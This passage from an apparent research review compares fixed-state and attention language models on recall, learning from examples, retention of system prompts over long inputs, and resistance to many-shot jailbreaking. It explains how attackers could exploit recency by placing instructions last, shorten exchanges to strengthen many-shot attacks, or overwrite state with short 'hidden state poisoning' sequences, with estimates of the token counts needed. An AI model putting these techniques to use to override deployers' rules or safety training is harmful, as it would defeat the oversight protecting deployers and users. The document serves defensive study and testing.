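On ordinary text, the newest fixed-state designs predict almost as well as attention models, and the remaining gap is concentrated in recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained one attention model and four fixed-state models (DeltaNet, Gated Linear Attention, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention), each with about 340 million parameters, on the same 15 billion tokens. They then compared how much probability the models gave to the correct next token. The last column below converts their figures into the typical probability from the fixed-state models as a share of the attention model's:

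| Token to predict | Extra loss of fixed-state models | Probability relative to attention |
|---|---|---|
| Most tokens | −0.02 to 0.04 | 96–102% |
| End of a rare two-token sequence that appeared earlier | 0.12 to 0.22 | 80–89% |
| Rare token last seen at least 512 tokens ago, after a different token | 0.02 to 0.20 | 82–98% |
| Rare token last seen at least 512 tokens ago, after the same token | 0.52 to 0.85 | 43–59% |

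The gap between attention models and fixed-state models is largest when the model could find the answer by matching an exact cue far back in the text. On trivia questions accompanied by a document containing the answer, the attention model gave that answer 16.4 per cent of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4 per cent. When the prompt instead repeated the four words just before the answer in the document, the scores were 73.8 and 60.3 per cent. A benchmark whose questions are worded differently from the document can therefore understate the gap in exact retrieval.

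Attention models also scored highest on six recall tests in *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), although new fixed-state variants narrowed the gap. Differences among fixed-state models are smaller. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports average recall scores of 29.9 for its model and 28.5 for RWKV-7, both at 1.3 billion parameters with the same state size and training data. Recall scores need some caution, because *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) found that the rankings on two common tests, SQuAD and FDA, reflected how models phrased their answers as much as what they retrieved.

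Long texts with many similar items remain very difficult for fixed-state models. *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) reports results on RULER, a benchmark that hides facts in long texts. On the easiest task, Gated DeltaNet's accuracy fell from 100 per cent at the shortest length to 46 per cent at the longest, where Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 93 per cent. On the hardest task, which surrounds the right item with many similar ones, both models scored zero at every length.

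More targeted training can reduce the gap. Lindqvist and Orvieto point out that only 1.7 per cent of the tokens in their sample of web text completed a rare two-token sequence from earlier in the text, so ordinary training rarely rewards exact recall. For the last fifth of training, they repeated sentences within the text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from a long context. With these changes, the fixed-state models matched the loss of an attention model with standard training on distant rare sequences, though their general language modelling became slightly worse.

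It is unknown whether this would work in much larger models. There is also little evidence on the latest version of Mamba, introduced in *Mamba-3* (2026). Yarden and colleagues found only small research models of this type, which were too weak to do the phone-book task reliably.

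## Learning from many examples in fixed-state models

Fixed-state models are poor at recalling exact items, but this may not protect them much against many-shot jailbreaking, which does not seem to depend on retrieving any particular example.

### Why recall and pattern learning can come apart

If a prompt lists a thousand names and phone numbers and ends with a question that could be about any of them, the model has to keep all thousand entries separate, because 999 of the numbers give no information about the last one. A prompt might instead contain a thousand exchanges in which an assistant complies with a request. The model then needs only an estimate of how the assistant behaves to continue the pattern, and every exchange adjusts that same estimate.

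A fixed state is well suited to the second task. Suppose a layer uses the simple gated update h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t, where x_t is 1 if the assistant complies in example t and 0 if it refuses. If g_t = 1/t, then h_t is exactly the share of compliant answers so far, for any number of examples. The layer stores only that number, not the individual exchanges. If the gate is constant, h_t is an average that gives recent examples more weight than older ones.

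Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) formalize this distinction in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*. In their task, a model reads a stream of inputs and noisy outputs that all follow one hidden rule, and it predicts each output before seeing it. They call keeping a running estimate of the rule "belief maintenance" and retrieving a particular earlier input "addressing". They measure how much more error a model accumulates than the best possible predictor.

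For belief maintenance, they prove that the simplest one-layer fixed-state model reaches the lowest excess error possible for any model that weights evidence only by its age. A one-layer attention model without softmax has at least 15 per cent more excess error. For retrieval by content, softmax attention has the advantage. To choose among R items, the fixed-state models they analyse need a state that grows almost in proportion to R, while softmax attention needs a width that grows only with the logarithm of R. In their experiments, as the number of items rose from 8 to 128, the width a transformer needed stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly.

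Arda and colleagues also studied how single-layer models weight old evidence after ordinary training. Transformers tended to weight evidence fairly evenly, while Mamba-2 learned weights that decayed exponentially with the evidence's age. Mamba-2's excess error was 1.9 times the transformer's when all the evidence was equally useful, but the transformer's was 4.3 times Mamba-2's when recent evidence was more useful. Different initializations largely closed both gaps, so training tends to produce the decay, but the architecture doesn't require it. A Mamba-2 model that weights evidence this way would learn mostly from the last examples in a many-shot prompt.

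### Small models trained on one task

Park and colleagues (2024) found the same split in practice in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*. They trained small transformers and Mamba models with roughly equal numbers of parameters from scratch on one task at a time. In linear regression, each prompt contained up to 41 input-output pairs generated by a new set of 20 hidden weights, and the model had to predict the next output. Mamba did about as well as the transformer for the same amount of training computation. When the models had to look up vectors among 32 stored pairs, the transformer's error in the largest configuration was below 0.0001, and Mamba's was 0.15.

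In one test, Park and colleagues used 512 examples, of which about 90 per cent were identical junk. Mamba learned the rule from the rest better than the transformer did, especially when the researchers then tested both on prompts without junk. The transformer did better on shorter prompts of 101 examples, where about half were junk that varied. A fixed-state model can evidently learn from about fifty useful examples spread among several hundred useless ones, at least when the useless ones are easy to recognise.

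Park and colleagues also used two artificial languages as a rough stand-in for real text. On GINC, which tests whether a model can infer a hidden theme from examples, Mamba scored 87.1 per cent with 64 examples and the transformer 84.2 per cent, a difference smaller than the margins of error. An LSTM, an older recurrent network that also has a fixed-size memory, scored 96.4 per cent. On RegBench, where each prompt follows the grammar of a newly invented language, Mamba reached 87.8 per cent after long training and the transformer 98.9 per cent.

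Attention therefore has an advantage on complicated patterns, but "the assistant always complies" is a much simpler pattern than a grammar. The main weakness of this evidence is that Park and colleagues trained their models specifically to learn from examples. A language model acquires that ability as a by-product of predicting text, and might acquire less of it.

*Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) proves that a simplified Mamba needs about as many examples as a softmax transformer on tasks where the output depends on a single hidden direction in the input. The proof assumes that forgetting is negligible, which may not hold for a prompt with hundreds of long exchanges.

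### Language models given examples

The evidence from full language models is more mixed. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) report in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* that Mamba closely matched transformers on both simple functions and language tasks. They also found that Mamba, like transformers, appears to improve its internal representation of the answer step by step. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* gives a similar account of many-shot jailbreaking, likening the harmful examples to a round of fine-tuning. If both accounts are right, Mamba already has the mechanism that the attack exploits.

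Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained a transformer and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same data. One of their tests was MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers, which they ran with no examples and with five:

| Training data | Model | No examples | Five examples | Gain (points) |
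|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 trillion tokens | Transformer | 38.32% | 46.28% | 7.96 |
| 1.1 trillion tokens | Mamba-2 | 28.94% | 29.19% | 0.25 |
| 3.5 trillion tokens | Transformer | 45.69% | 50.07% | 4.38 |
| 3.5 trillion tokens | Mamba-2 | 47.25% | 48.70% | 1.45 |

(The paper's text attributes the gain of 1.45 points to a hybrid model, but its tables show that the figure belongs to the pure Mamba-2.)

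Examples helped the transformer more in both cases, although part of the difference comes from the format of the test. MMLU normally lists four lettered answers and scores the letter the model prefers. In another version, the model sees only the question, and Waleffe and colleagues compare how probable it finds the text of each answer. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 37.68 per cent on this version without examples and 38.17 per cent with five, while the transformer scored 37.26 and 39.24 per cent. Examples still helped the transformer more, but by a much smaller margin. Waleffe and colleagues conclude that Mamba-2 had the same knowledge as the transformer but needed more training to connect an answer with its letter.

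The transformer also scored higher on their longer tests. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by type after seeing examples, Mamba-2 scored 54 and the transformer 68. On a version of TriviaQA with examples in the prompt, Mamba-2 scored 77.77 and the transformer 83.65. These prompts averaged about 7,000 and 12,000 tokens, but both models had trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The scores therefore reflect both how well a model learns from examples and how well it handles prompts longer than its training sequences.

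Waleffe and colleagues found another sign that a state can lose details without losing everything. When their fixed-state models gave the wrong number in the phone-book test, it often had several of the right digits in the right places, which they call "fuzzy memory". Partly correct recall isn't enough to look up a phone number, but a similarly imprecise memory of two hundred compliant answers could still make a model more likely to comply with the next request.

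Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongICLBench*, ran the closest available test to a many-shot prompt, with hundreds of harmless examples. On BANKING77, one of their six datasets, a model sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. Li and colleagues gave each model between one and five examples per category:

| Examples | Approximate tokens | Llama-2-7B-32K | RWKV-5 | Mamba-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
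| 77 | 2,000 | 30.2% | 8.6% | 0% |
| 154 | 4,000 | 70.4% | 21.2% | 0% |
| 231 | 7,000 | 72.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 308 | 9,000 | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 385 | 14,000 | 77.2% | 0% | 0% |

These low scores may reflect the length of the sequences on which the models trained, rather than an inability of fixed-state models to learn from many examples, so they are weak evidence that such models would be hard to jailbreak this way. RWKV-5's score more than doubled between 77 and 154 examples, and collapsed only after the prompt exceeded 4,000 tokens, the length of its training sequences. Mamba had trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens. Guessing among 77 categories would give a score of about 1.3 per cent, so a score of zero probably means that the model wasn't producing valid category names.

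Two attention models, Gemma-7B and a version of Llama 2 with an extended context window, also scored zero throughout. Mamba was less than half the size of the 7-billion-parameter models it competed with. (The paper lists RWKV-5 at 3 billion parameters in one place and 7 billion in others.)

The task also requires more than a single summary, because the model has to keep 77 categories apart. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) addresses this problem by separating tasks that test retrieval of examples from tasks that require understanding the whole prompt. Its results also show that attention models do not keep improving as the prompt gets longer. Most models struggled to retrieve examples beyond 32,000 tokens, and every model got worse at the whole-prompt tasks between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. A many-shot jailbreak is probably closer to the whole-prompt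 tasks, but it is simpler than either kind.

### What the power law would predict

A fixed state could weaken a many-shot attack either because the model learns less from every example or because it learns normally but forgets the older ones. These possibilities have different curves under the power law. With C = 4 and K = 0, as in the earlier illustration, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer after n examples is 4/n^α.

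In that illustration, 256 examples raise the probability of the harmful answer to 78 per cent with α = 0.5. With α = 0.2, they lower the negative log-likelihood only to 4/3.03 = 1.32, a probability of 27 per cent. If α is 0.5 but the state keeps only the equivalent of 32 examples, the negative log-likelihood stops falling at 4/√32 = 0.71, a probability of 49 per cent.

| Examples in the prompt | α = 0.5, nothing forgotten | α = 0.2, nothing forgotten | α = 0.5, at most 32 examples kept |
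|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 16 | 37% | 10% | 37% |
| 32 | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| 64 | 61% | 18% | 49% |
| 256 | 78% | 27% | 49% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 37% | 49% |

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any model. The two weaknesses, slow learning and forgetting, would protect a model against different attacks. Slow learning helps from the start, and with α = 0.2 an attacker would need about a million examples to reach 78 per cent. Forgetting gives no protection until the prompt exceeds what the state can keep, but after that, more examples don't help the attacker. The slow-learning model would overtake the forgetting model only after about 5,800 examples.

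The figure of 32 can follow from quite ordinary forgetting. Suppose a share s of the state survives from one example to the next. The latest example then has weight 1, the one before it s, the one before that s², and so on. An average with these weights is as reliable as a plain average of

(1 + s) / (1 − s)

examples, if each is equally informative. If 99.9 per cent of the state survives each token and an exchange takes about 62 tokens, s is 0.94 and the state keeps the equivalent of 32 examples. Exchanges of 340 tokens, about the average length in the longest attack by Anil and colleagues, would leave the equivalent of only six, and the probability would stop at about 20 per cent. An attacker could therefore gain by making the exchanges shorter.

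This protection is sensitive to the rate of forgetting. If 99.99 per cent of the state survived each token, the short exchanges would add up to the equivalent of 320 examples, and the limit would rise to 80 per cent. Because Mamba's decay depends on the token, the model could also learn to keep an estimate of the assistant's behaviour while discarding the wording of each exchange.

The comparisons between models don't settle which curve is right. Mamba's regression results suggest that it can learn a simple pattern at a normal rate. If so, the fading weights that Arda and colleagues observed would produce a limit like the one in the last column. The small gains on MMLU fit slower learning better, but a test with only zero or five examples cannot establish an exponent. A well-trained fixed-state model might also follow the first column and be about as vulnerable as an attention model.

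### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have tested many-shot jailbreaking on a pure fixed-state model. Someone may have tested an individual model, such as Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-7 or Codestral Mamba, without the result becoming widely known. But the claim that these models resist the attack is currently inferred from their performance on harmless tasks.

The best-matched models were trained on short sequences, which limits how many examples a test can include. Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, enough for about six exchanges of 340 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter models that Waleffe and colleagues trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens have room for about twelve. Claude 2.0 hardly ever complied with malicious requests after eight examples, so an attack of this size might have no measurable effect on any model. With exchanges of 62 tokens,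 the two lengths allow about 33 and 66 examples, which would be enough to start measuring how the success rate changes with the number of examples. Beyond those lengths, a drop in the success rate could mean that the model had stopped working properly, as RWKV-5 seems to have done on BANKING77.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses a fixed-state model with a jailbreak benchmark, but it studies how to detect attacks, not whether the model resists them. It tests a detector built on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. The detector classifies the attacker's prompt and ignores the model's answer. For comparison, the paper also applied two judges that read the answers, and both returned a score of 0.0. The paper attributes these scores to a mismatch between the judges and the model, which had no safety training and did not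 produce recognisable refusals. The scores don't show whether the model was safe.

### How a weak model can look safe

This problem would affect almost any comparison between existing models. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model both agrees to help and manages to give a harmful answer. Suppose an attention model refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests and gives a usable answer to 90 per cent of the rest. Its attack success rate is 54 per cent. A weaker fixed-state model refuses only 10 requests but can answer just 30 per cent of the others, for a success rate of 27 per cent. It looks twice as safe although it refuses a quarter as often. (These numbers are invented.)

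A fixed-state model that never learned to refuse will comply with harmful requests without any examples. Its high attack success rate doesn't show whether its memory makes it vulnerable, and adding examples can raise that rate only slightly. Anil and colleagues also found that larger models could often be jailbroken with fewer examples. Many fixed-state models are small, so they could look resistant because of their size alone.

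To remove these differences, researchers would need to train an attention model and a fixed-state model of the same size on the same data and give both the same safety training. The two should refuse equally often when the prompt contains no examples, and do equally well on harmless requests placed after harmless exchanges of the same total length. Testing a copy of each model without safety training would show how many of the harmful answers the model could give. Because Kim and colleagues found that filler alone can weaken refusals, the test would also need prompts of the same length without harmful examples.

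Some of the behaviours that Anil and colleagues tested would make the comparison easier. Insulting a user takes little skill, so a weak model can do it as readily as a strong one. The yes-or-no questions about psychopathy would also help. If the harmful answer is "yes" for half of them and "no" for the rest, a confused model that answers at random will give the harmful answer about half the time, so its confusion is unlikely to be mistaken for safety.

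The most informative measurement would be the exponent on both harmful and harmless examples for the same pair of models. If the fixed-state model had a smaller exponent on both, its resistance would come from learning less from prompts in general, which would probably also make it less useful. If the exponents differed only on harmful examples, a general weakness in learning from examples would not explain the resistance.

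## Whether a system prompt survives a long input

A fixed-state model that loses the early examples in a many-shot attack may also lose the deployer's instructions, because they are the oldest text in the prompt. In experiments, some models retrieve early text less reliably than recent text, while others discard so little old text that they stop working on long inputs.

### How an early instruction fades

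If a layer keeps 0.999 of its state at each token, 37 per cent of an instruction's direct contribution remains after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000. For half to remain after 10,000 tokens, the layer would need to keep an average of about 0.99993 of its state at each token.

These figures can understate how much of a rule survives. When a rule affects how the model processes the next sentence, the model's representation of that sentence carries traces of the rule, and later layers write those traces to their own states as new material.

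Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that a token's influence on a single layer's output decays exponentially with distance if every survival factor lies between 0 and 1. They define influence as how much the output changes when the earlier input changes slightly. They measured the same exponential decay in Mamba models of several sizes, before and during training.

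The rate of decay depends on the largest survival factor, which can be very close to 1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stuffed Mamba* that some heads (parallel units with separate states) in a Mamba-2 layer still held more than 99.7 per cent of the first token's contribution after about 8,000 tokens. That implies an average survival factor of at least 0.9999996 per token. At that rate, the contribution would take nearly two million tokens to halve.

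Mamba-2 computes the survival factor as exp(−aΔ_t), where Δ_t is the step size and a is a positive number that each head learns in training. A head can keep the factor near 1 by making the step size small, but this also keeps new tokens out of the state. A head that learns a small value of a can preserve old text and still write new text strongly, but its state then accumulates more and more material.

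Training determines which heads retain text and for how long. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the next token in sequences of limited length, so it does not directly teach the model to preserve an opening line for 50,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters on 512-token sequences and tested it at intervals. As training went on, the model got better at retrieving a number from texts of up to 512 tokens and worse at retrieving one from longer texts.

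### Collapse beyond the training length

Chen and colleagues also tested the public Mamba-2 models on passkey retrieval, where a model must find a five-digit number in long filler text. All but the smallest were almost perfect up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens, they did poorly or failed completely, even when the number was near the end. If the state had faded, the models should have kept the most recent text. Chen and colleagues conclude that this failure, called state collapse, occurred because the models had not learned to forget, so old tokens piled up and interfered with everything else.

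A collapsed model is unlikely to follow either the deployer's rule or an attacker's instruction reliably. Chen and colleagues improved such a model's predictions on long texts with two methods that need no retraining, but both would remove a system prompt over time. The first multiplies the survival factor by 0.9999 at every token and reduces how strongly new tokens are written to the state. The multiplier alone would leave a rule at 37 per cent of its original strength after 10,000 tokens and 0.7 per cent after 50,000. The second subtracts everything older than a fixed number of tokens, which would eventually include the rule.

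Training on longer sequences worked better. Chen and colleagues found that the minimum training length needed for a model to learn to forget grew in proportion to the size of its state, apart from a small constant. After such training, the 370-million-parameter model retrieved passkeys almost perfectly from 256,000 tokens, so a model can learn to forget most text and still keep one item. However, the filler in this test was repetitive, so the model had little else to store.

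Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, explain the failure differently. They argue that a model learns to use only the states it encounters during training, which start at zero and cover short texts. On longer texts, it reaches states it has never learned to handle. (They give 2,048 tokens as the training length of the public Mamba-2 models, while Chen and colleagues give 8,000.)

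Comparing a model's predictions for a full text with its predictions when the beginning is missing shows how much the early text affects them. On 8,192-token texts, the predictions of the largest Mamba-2 model tested this way depended heavily on the earliest tokens. Those tokens were interfering with the model's use of the recent text, so the result doesn't mean that it would follow an instruction at the start.

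Their main remedy, state passing, starts most training sequences from the final state of another, unrelated sequence. With 100 extra training steps, Mamba-2 models remained stable up to 32,000 tokens. With 500 steps, about 0.1 per cent of the original training, the length models could handle rose from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The training sequences stayed short, so Chen and colleagues' minimum length does not apply when the starting state varies.

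State passing could make a model worse at keeping system prompts. It reduced the influence of distant text, and in Gated Linear Attention, tokens more than 512 positions back had little effect on the output. The inherited state comes from an unrelated text, so the model may learn to ignore old material. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu got similar results by carrying the state from one part of a long text to the next, where there would be some use in keeping it.

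Training on the right task can teach a recurrent model to retain a specific item through a long input. Researchers fine-tuned Mamba-2 models to retrieve a passkey from 2,048-token sequences, using starting states that resembled those the models reach after reading real text. The 780-million-parameter model then retrieved the passkey every time from texts of 256,000 tokens. Similar training might help a model retain a system prompt, but a system prompt has to affect behaviour throughout a conversation, while a passkey only has to be repeated once.

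### Where models retrieve text best

The start of the prompt is not always the worst place for information. In *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?*, Huang (2024) compared a Mamba-2 model and a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters each and the same training data. He also tested a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model that had trained under different conditions. The models had to retrieve a single item placed at different points in a text:

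| Model | Text length | Item at start | Item in middle | Item at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | Training length | 59% | 39% | 66% |
| Transformer | Training length | 53% | 26% | 56% |
| RWKV | Training length | 82% | 80% | 100% |
| Mamba-2 | Twice training length | 27% | 19% | 22% |
| Transformer | Twice training length | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RWKV | Twice training length | 33% | 37% | 100% |

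Within the training length, Mamba-2 and the transformer both did worse in the middle of the text than at either end. The transformer failed completely on longer texts, so exceeding the training length is a problem for attention models too. At twice its training length, RWKV scored 33 per cent at the start of the text but 99.6 per cent one-fifth of the way through, so its accuracy did not decline smoothly with the age of the information.

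The type of filler also has a large effect that the averages don't show. On the longer texts, Mamba-2's average of 27 per cent for an item at the start comes from a score of 80 per cent when the filler was a repeated sentence and zero on both tests that used essays. Repetitive filler can therefore make a model's memory look much better than it would be after a real document.

Wang and colleagues found a clearer bias toward recent text in Codestral-Mamba. They placed a statement in a long document and asked the model to retrieve it. The statement was false, so the model could not answer from its training. Codestral-Mamba did better when the statement was near the end than near the beginning, while the transformer Mistral-7B did about equally well at all positions. The two models are similar in size but were trained differently, so the memory design may not account for the whole difference.

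### Changing the beginning or the end

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of changing early or late input, though in image classifiers rather than language models. They fed the models each image from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, as a sequence of 1,024 pixels and replaced either the first or last 32 with random noise. The models classified the image after reading the last pixel.

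| Model | Accuracy without noise | First 32 pixels replaced | Last 32 pixels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3, an earlier state space model | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

Noise in about 3 per cent of the input reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to chance when the noise was at the end, but had little effect when it was at the beginning. The transformer depended more on the beginning of the input. In a second test, Wang and colleagues replaced part of each image with pixels from a picture of a horse. The fixed-state models were much more likely to answer "horse" when the replaced part was at the end.

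Wang and colleagues infer from these results that an attacker could easily bypass a fixed-state language model's system prompt by adding instructions at the end. The risk is plausible, but they did not test it. H3's much smaller loss suggests that the preference for recent input varies a lot among fixed-state designs.

They also argue that safety training may not solve the problem, because their theorem holds for any weights. This argument is less convincing because, although the theorem rules out perfect retention in the layers it covers, a factor of 0.9999996 would preserve nearly all of a token's contribution over any ordinary prompt.

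Wang and colleagues' remedy goes further and fixes the survival factor of one part of the state at 1. In a two-layer Mamba, this raised accuracy at recalling 256 key-value pairs from 36 to 56 per cent. In a four-layer model that also had the factor of another part fixed at 0, so that this second part held only the current token, accuracy reached 82 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for an unmodified four-layer model. The part fixed at 1 might preserve a system prompt, but it would also accumulate everything that came afterwards.

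### System-prompt drift in attention models

An attention model can also stop following a system prompt that remains in its cache. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested Llama 2 (70B) and GPT-3.5 with 100 system prompts, such as an instruction to answer in French. Two copies of the same model talked to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. At each round, the researchers replaced the other speaker's message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed the system prompt.

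Both models drifted significantly from their system prompts within eight rounds. Llama 2 also began to follow the other speaker's system prompt, although it had seen only the messages written under that prompt. This happened without an attacker, but it resembles the pattern learning behind many-shot jailbreaking.

Li and colleagues looked for a cause in a smaller Llama 2 model. In the attention head they present, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote an answer, then dropped sharply after the next user message. This is only a correlation between attention and obedience, but the large model followed the system prompt better when they increased the attention on it, which supports a causal link. Their method replaces a share π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent.

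The intervention somewhat reduced general performance. It also relies on separate cache entries for the system prompt, so it has no direct equivalent in a fixed-state model, where the state has mixed the prompt with later text.

These models date from 2023, and newer ones may drift less. *Constitutional adapters* also found that a safety system prompt stopped helping when the input contained long padding, so the problem is not limited to those two models. An attention model at least still has the rule in its context, so it can respond to a reminder or a change in attention.

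### Keeping a rule and applying it

None of these experiments gives a fixed-state chatbot a rule and checks whether it still obeys after a long input. The closest is the phone-book test by Yarden and colleagues, which puts the instruction before the list. The models failed to use the instruction properly while reading the list. Forgetting the name does not explain this failure, because the prompt names the person twice at the start and again at the end.

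Some rules in a system prompt, such as "Answer in French", need to be available only when the model writes its answer, while others, such as "Ignore any instructions inside documents", have to affect how the model processes each document. A fixed-state model could retain the second kind of rule and still store an attacker's instruction in its state before the rule took effect. Repeating the rule after the document might influence the answer, but the model could not reread the document.

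Yarden and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Codestral-Mamba was consistently more accurate than NVIDIA's base model, and they suggest that instruction tuning is the reason. They used phone books of 400 entries instead of 150 for most of Codestral-Mamba's tests. If instruction tuning does explain the higher accuracy, training could also improve adherence to system prompts, although the two models differ in other ways too.

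Li and colleagues' method would provide a more direct test. Researchers could give matched fixed-state and attention models the same rules and insert increasing amounts of ordinary text before each test question. They would need to compare each result with the model's score on a short prompt, because a weak model might not follow the rules even without the added text. Separate tests below and above the training length would distinguish gradual forgetting from a collapse on inputs longer than those used in training.

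### Who writes last

In a model that favours recent text, the last writer has an advantage. Suppose a system prompt comes 3,000 tokens before the answer and an attacker's instruction comes 200 tokens before it. If the state keeps 0.999 per token, 5 per cent of the rule's original contribution remains, compared with 82 per cent of the attacker's. If the deployer repeats the rule 50 tokens before the answer, 95 per cent of the reminder remains. With a factor of 0.99999, the original rule and the attack would retain 97 and 99.8 per cent, and the order would hardly matter. (These are illustrative weights, not chances of obedience.)

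The deployer can use this advantage because its software assembles the prompt. The software can place a reminder after the user's message or a retrieved document, and neither the user nor the document's author can add anything after it. In a longer task, however, each new web page or tool result comes after the previous reminder, so the software would have to repeat the reminder each time.

One disadvantage of putting a rule only at the end is that the model reads the document without knowing what to look for. Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, studied this by having models find the item shared by two lists. A model has to remember the first list while reading the second, so it needs less memory if the shorter list comes first. They trained small models with Based, a fixed-state design, on lists of up to 1,024 items. The models were more accurate when the shorter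 list came first, and the difference tended to be larger for models with smaller states.

A system prompt is usually much shorter than the documents that follow, so by this reasoning it should come first. Putting it last would keep it recent when the model responds. Including it in both places offers both advantages, but the model has to read it twice.

### What repetition gains and costs

Arora and colleagues tested a broader form of repetition. They gave language models a document and a question, then repeated both before asking for an answer. The model therefore processed the second copy of the document with the question already in its input, so it could pick out the relevant parts. They also proved that with two readings, a fixed-state model can solve the list task with memory proportional to the shorter list, regardless of which list comes first.

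The paper reports an average gain of 11.0 points, with a spread of 1.3, for 16 models on six tasks that require information from a document. It describes all 16 as fixed-state models, but its table shows that two are transformers, and the average includes them. The 14 fixed-state models alone gained an average of 11.3 points.

The transformers improved too, so only part of the gain can come from overcoming the limits of a fixed state. The comparison is closest for models with 1.3 billion parameters and the same training data:

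| Training tokens | Model | Read once | Read twice | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | Transformer | 42.5% | 51.1% | 8.6 |
| 10 billion | Mamba | 25.1% | 38.2% | 13.1 |
| 50 billion | Transformer | 47.8% | 57.8% | 10.0 |
| 50 billion | Mamba | 34.7% | 46.5% | 11.8 |

With more training data, reading the prompt twice brought Mamba close to a transformer that read it once. But the second reading helped Mamba 1.8 points more than it helped the transformer, down from 4.5.

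Repeating the prompt doubles the time needed to read it. In Arora and colleagues' speed test, with 32,768 tokens and a batch size of 16, their implementation of Based took 4.5 milliseconds for one reading and 9.0 for two. A fast implementation of standard attention took 107.8 milliseconds for one reading. The added length could be a bigger problem than the added time, because it could push a model trained on 2,048-token sequences towards collapse. Most of their prompts held up to 1,000 tokens, or 2,000 after repetition, but a 1,500-token prompt would reach 3,000.

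Repeating the whole prompt also has a security disadvantage, because it repeats any attack in the document. A deployer could instead repeat only the system prompt, which might add just 200 tokens to a 20,000-token input. Li and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 by inserting the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. It reduced drift, particularly in later rounds, but lowered scores on general exam questions and used a substantial part of the context window. Neither experiment measured whether repeating the system prompt helps a fixed-state model follow it, because Llama 2 is an attention model and Arora and colleagues tested how well models answered questions, not whether they obeyed rules.

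## Short texts that erase a fixed state, and how to detect them

Long inputs can make a fixed-state model forget its system prompt gradually. An attacker might cause the same loss much faster by placing a few well-chosen tokens in the middle of a document, which Le Mercier and colleagues call hidden state poisoning. The attacker's text doesn't have to contain a harmful request, because it only has to make the model lose what it read earlier. In Le Mercier and colleagues' experiments, short texts made Mamba modestly worse at answering questions about earlier material, but the decline may not have come from erasing the state.

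### How a few tokens can overwrite the state

Each token influences how much of a Mamba layer's state survives, so an attacker can look for tokens that make the layer discard a lot and write their own content strongly. One token is unlikely to clear the state, because the step size, which affects how much the layer discards, has an upper limit in a trained model with a fixed vocabulary. But the fractions that survive each token multiply, so several such tokens in a row can erase much more of the state than one can.

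Le Mercier and colleagues work out how long the sequence has to be. Let ‖h‖ be the size of the state before the attack, and let ρ be the largest share of any part of the state that survives one of the attacker's tokens. If ρ is below 1, at most ρ^L ‖h‖ of the old state remains after L tokens. If the last token writes new material of size m, the new material outweighs the old when

ρ^L ‖h‖ < m

Taking logarithms and dividing by log ρ, which is negative, gives

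L > log(‖h‖ / m) / (−log ρ)

Suppose the old state is 50 times as large as the new material. With ρ = 0.5, the attacker needs more than ln(50) / ln(1/0.5) = 3.91 / 0.693 = 5.6 tokens, so at least six. With ρ = 0.9, the attacker needs more than 37.1 tokens, so at least 38.

| Largest surviving share per token (ρ) | Tokens until the new material outweighs the old | Tokens until the old is below 1% of the new |
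|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 81 |
| 0.99 | 390 | 848 |
| 0.999 | 3,911 | 8,513 |

The condition is a weak test of erasure. With ρ = 0.5, what remains of the old state after six tokens is still 78 per cent as large as the new material. Reducing that ratio to 1 per cent takes 13 tokens, still only about a sentence. With ρ = 0.999, the attacker needs thousands of tokens, and the attack is no faster than ordinary forgetting.

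A short attack also has to work on every part of the state, because ρ is the largest surviving share, not the average. Chen and colleagues found Mamba-2 heads that kept at least 0.9999996 of their state per token on average. At that rate, it would take almost 10 million tokens for the new material to outweigh the old. But they measured this on ordinary filler text, and an attacker's tokens might produce much larger step sizes in the same heads.

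The argument also applies to Mamba-2, except that all the numbers in a head share a single survival factor. A token that brings this factor close to zero therefore clears the whole head. But the attacker has to do this in many heads at once, so effective texts may be harder to find.

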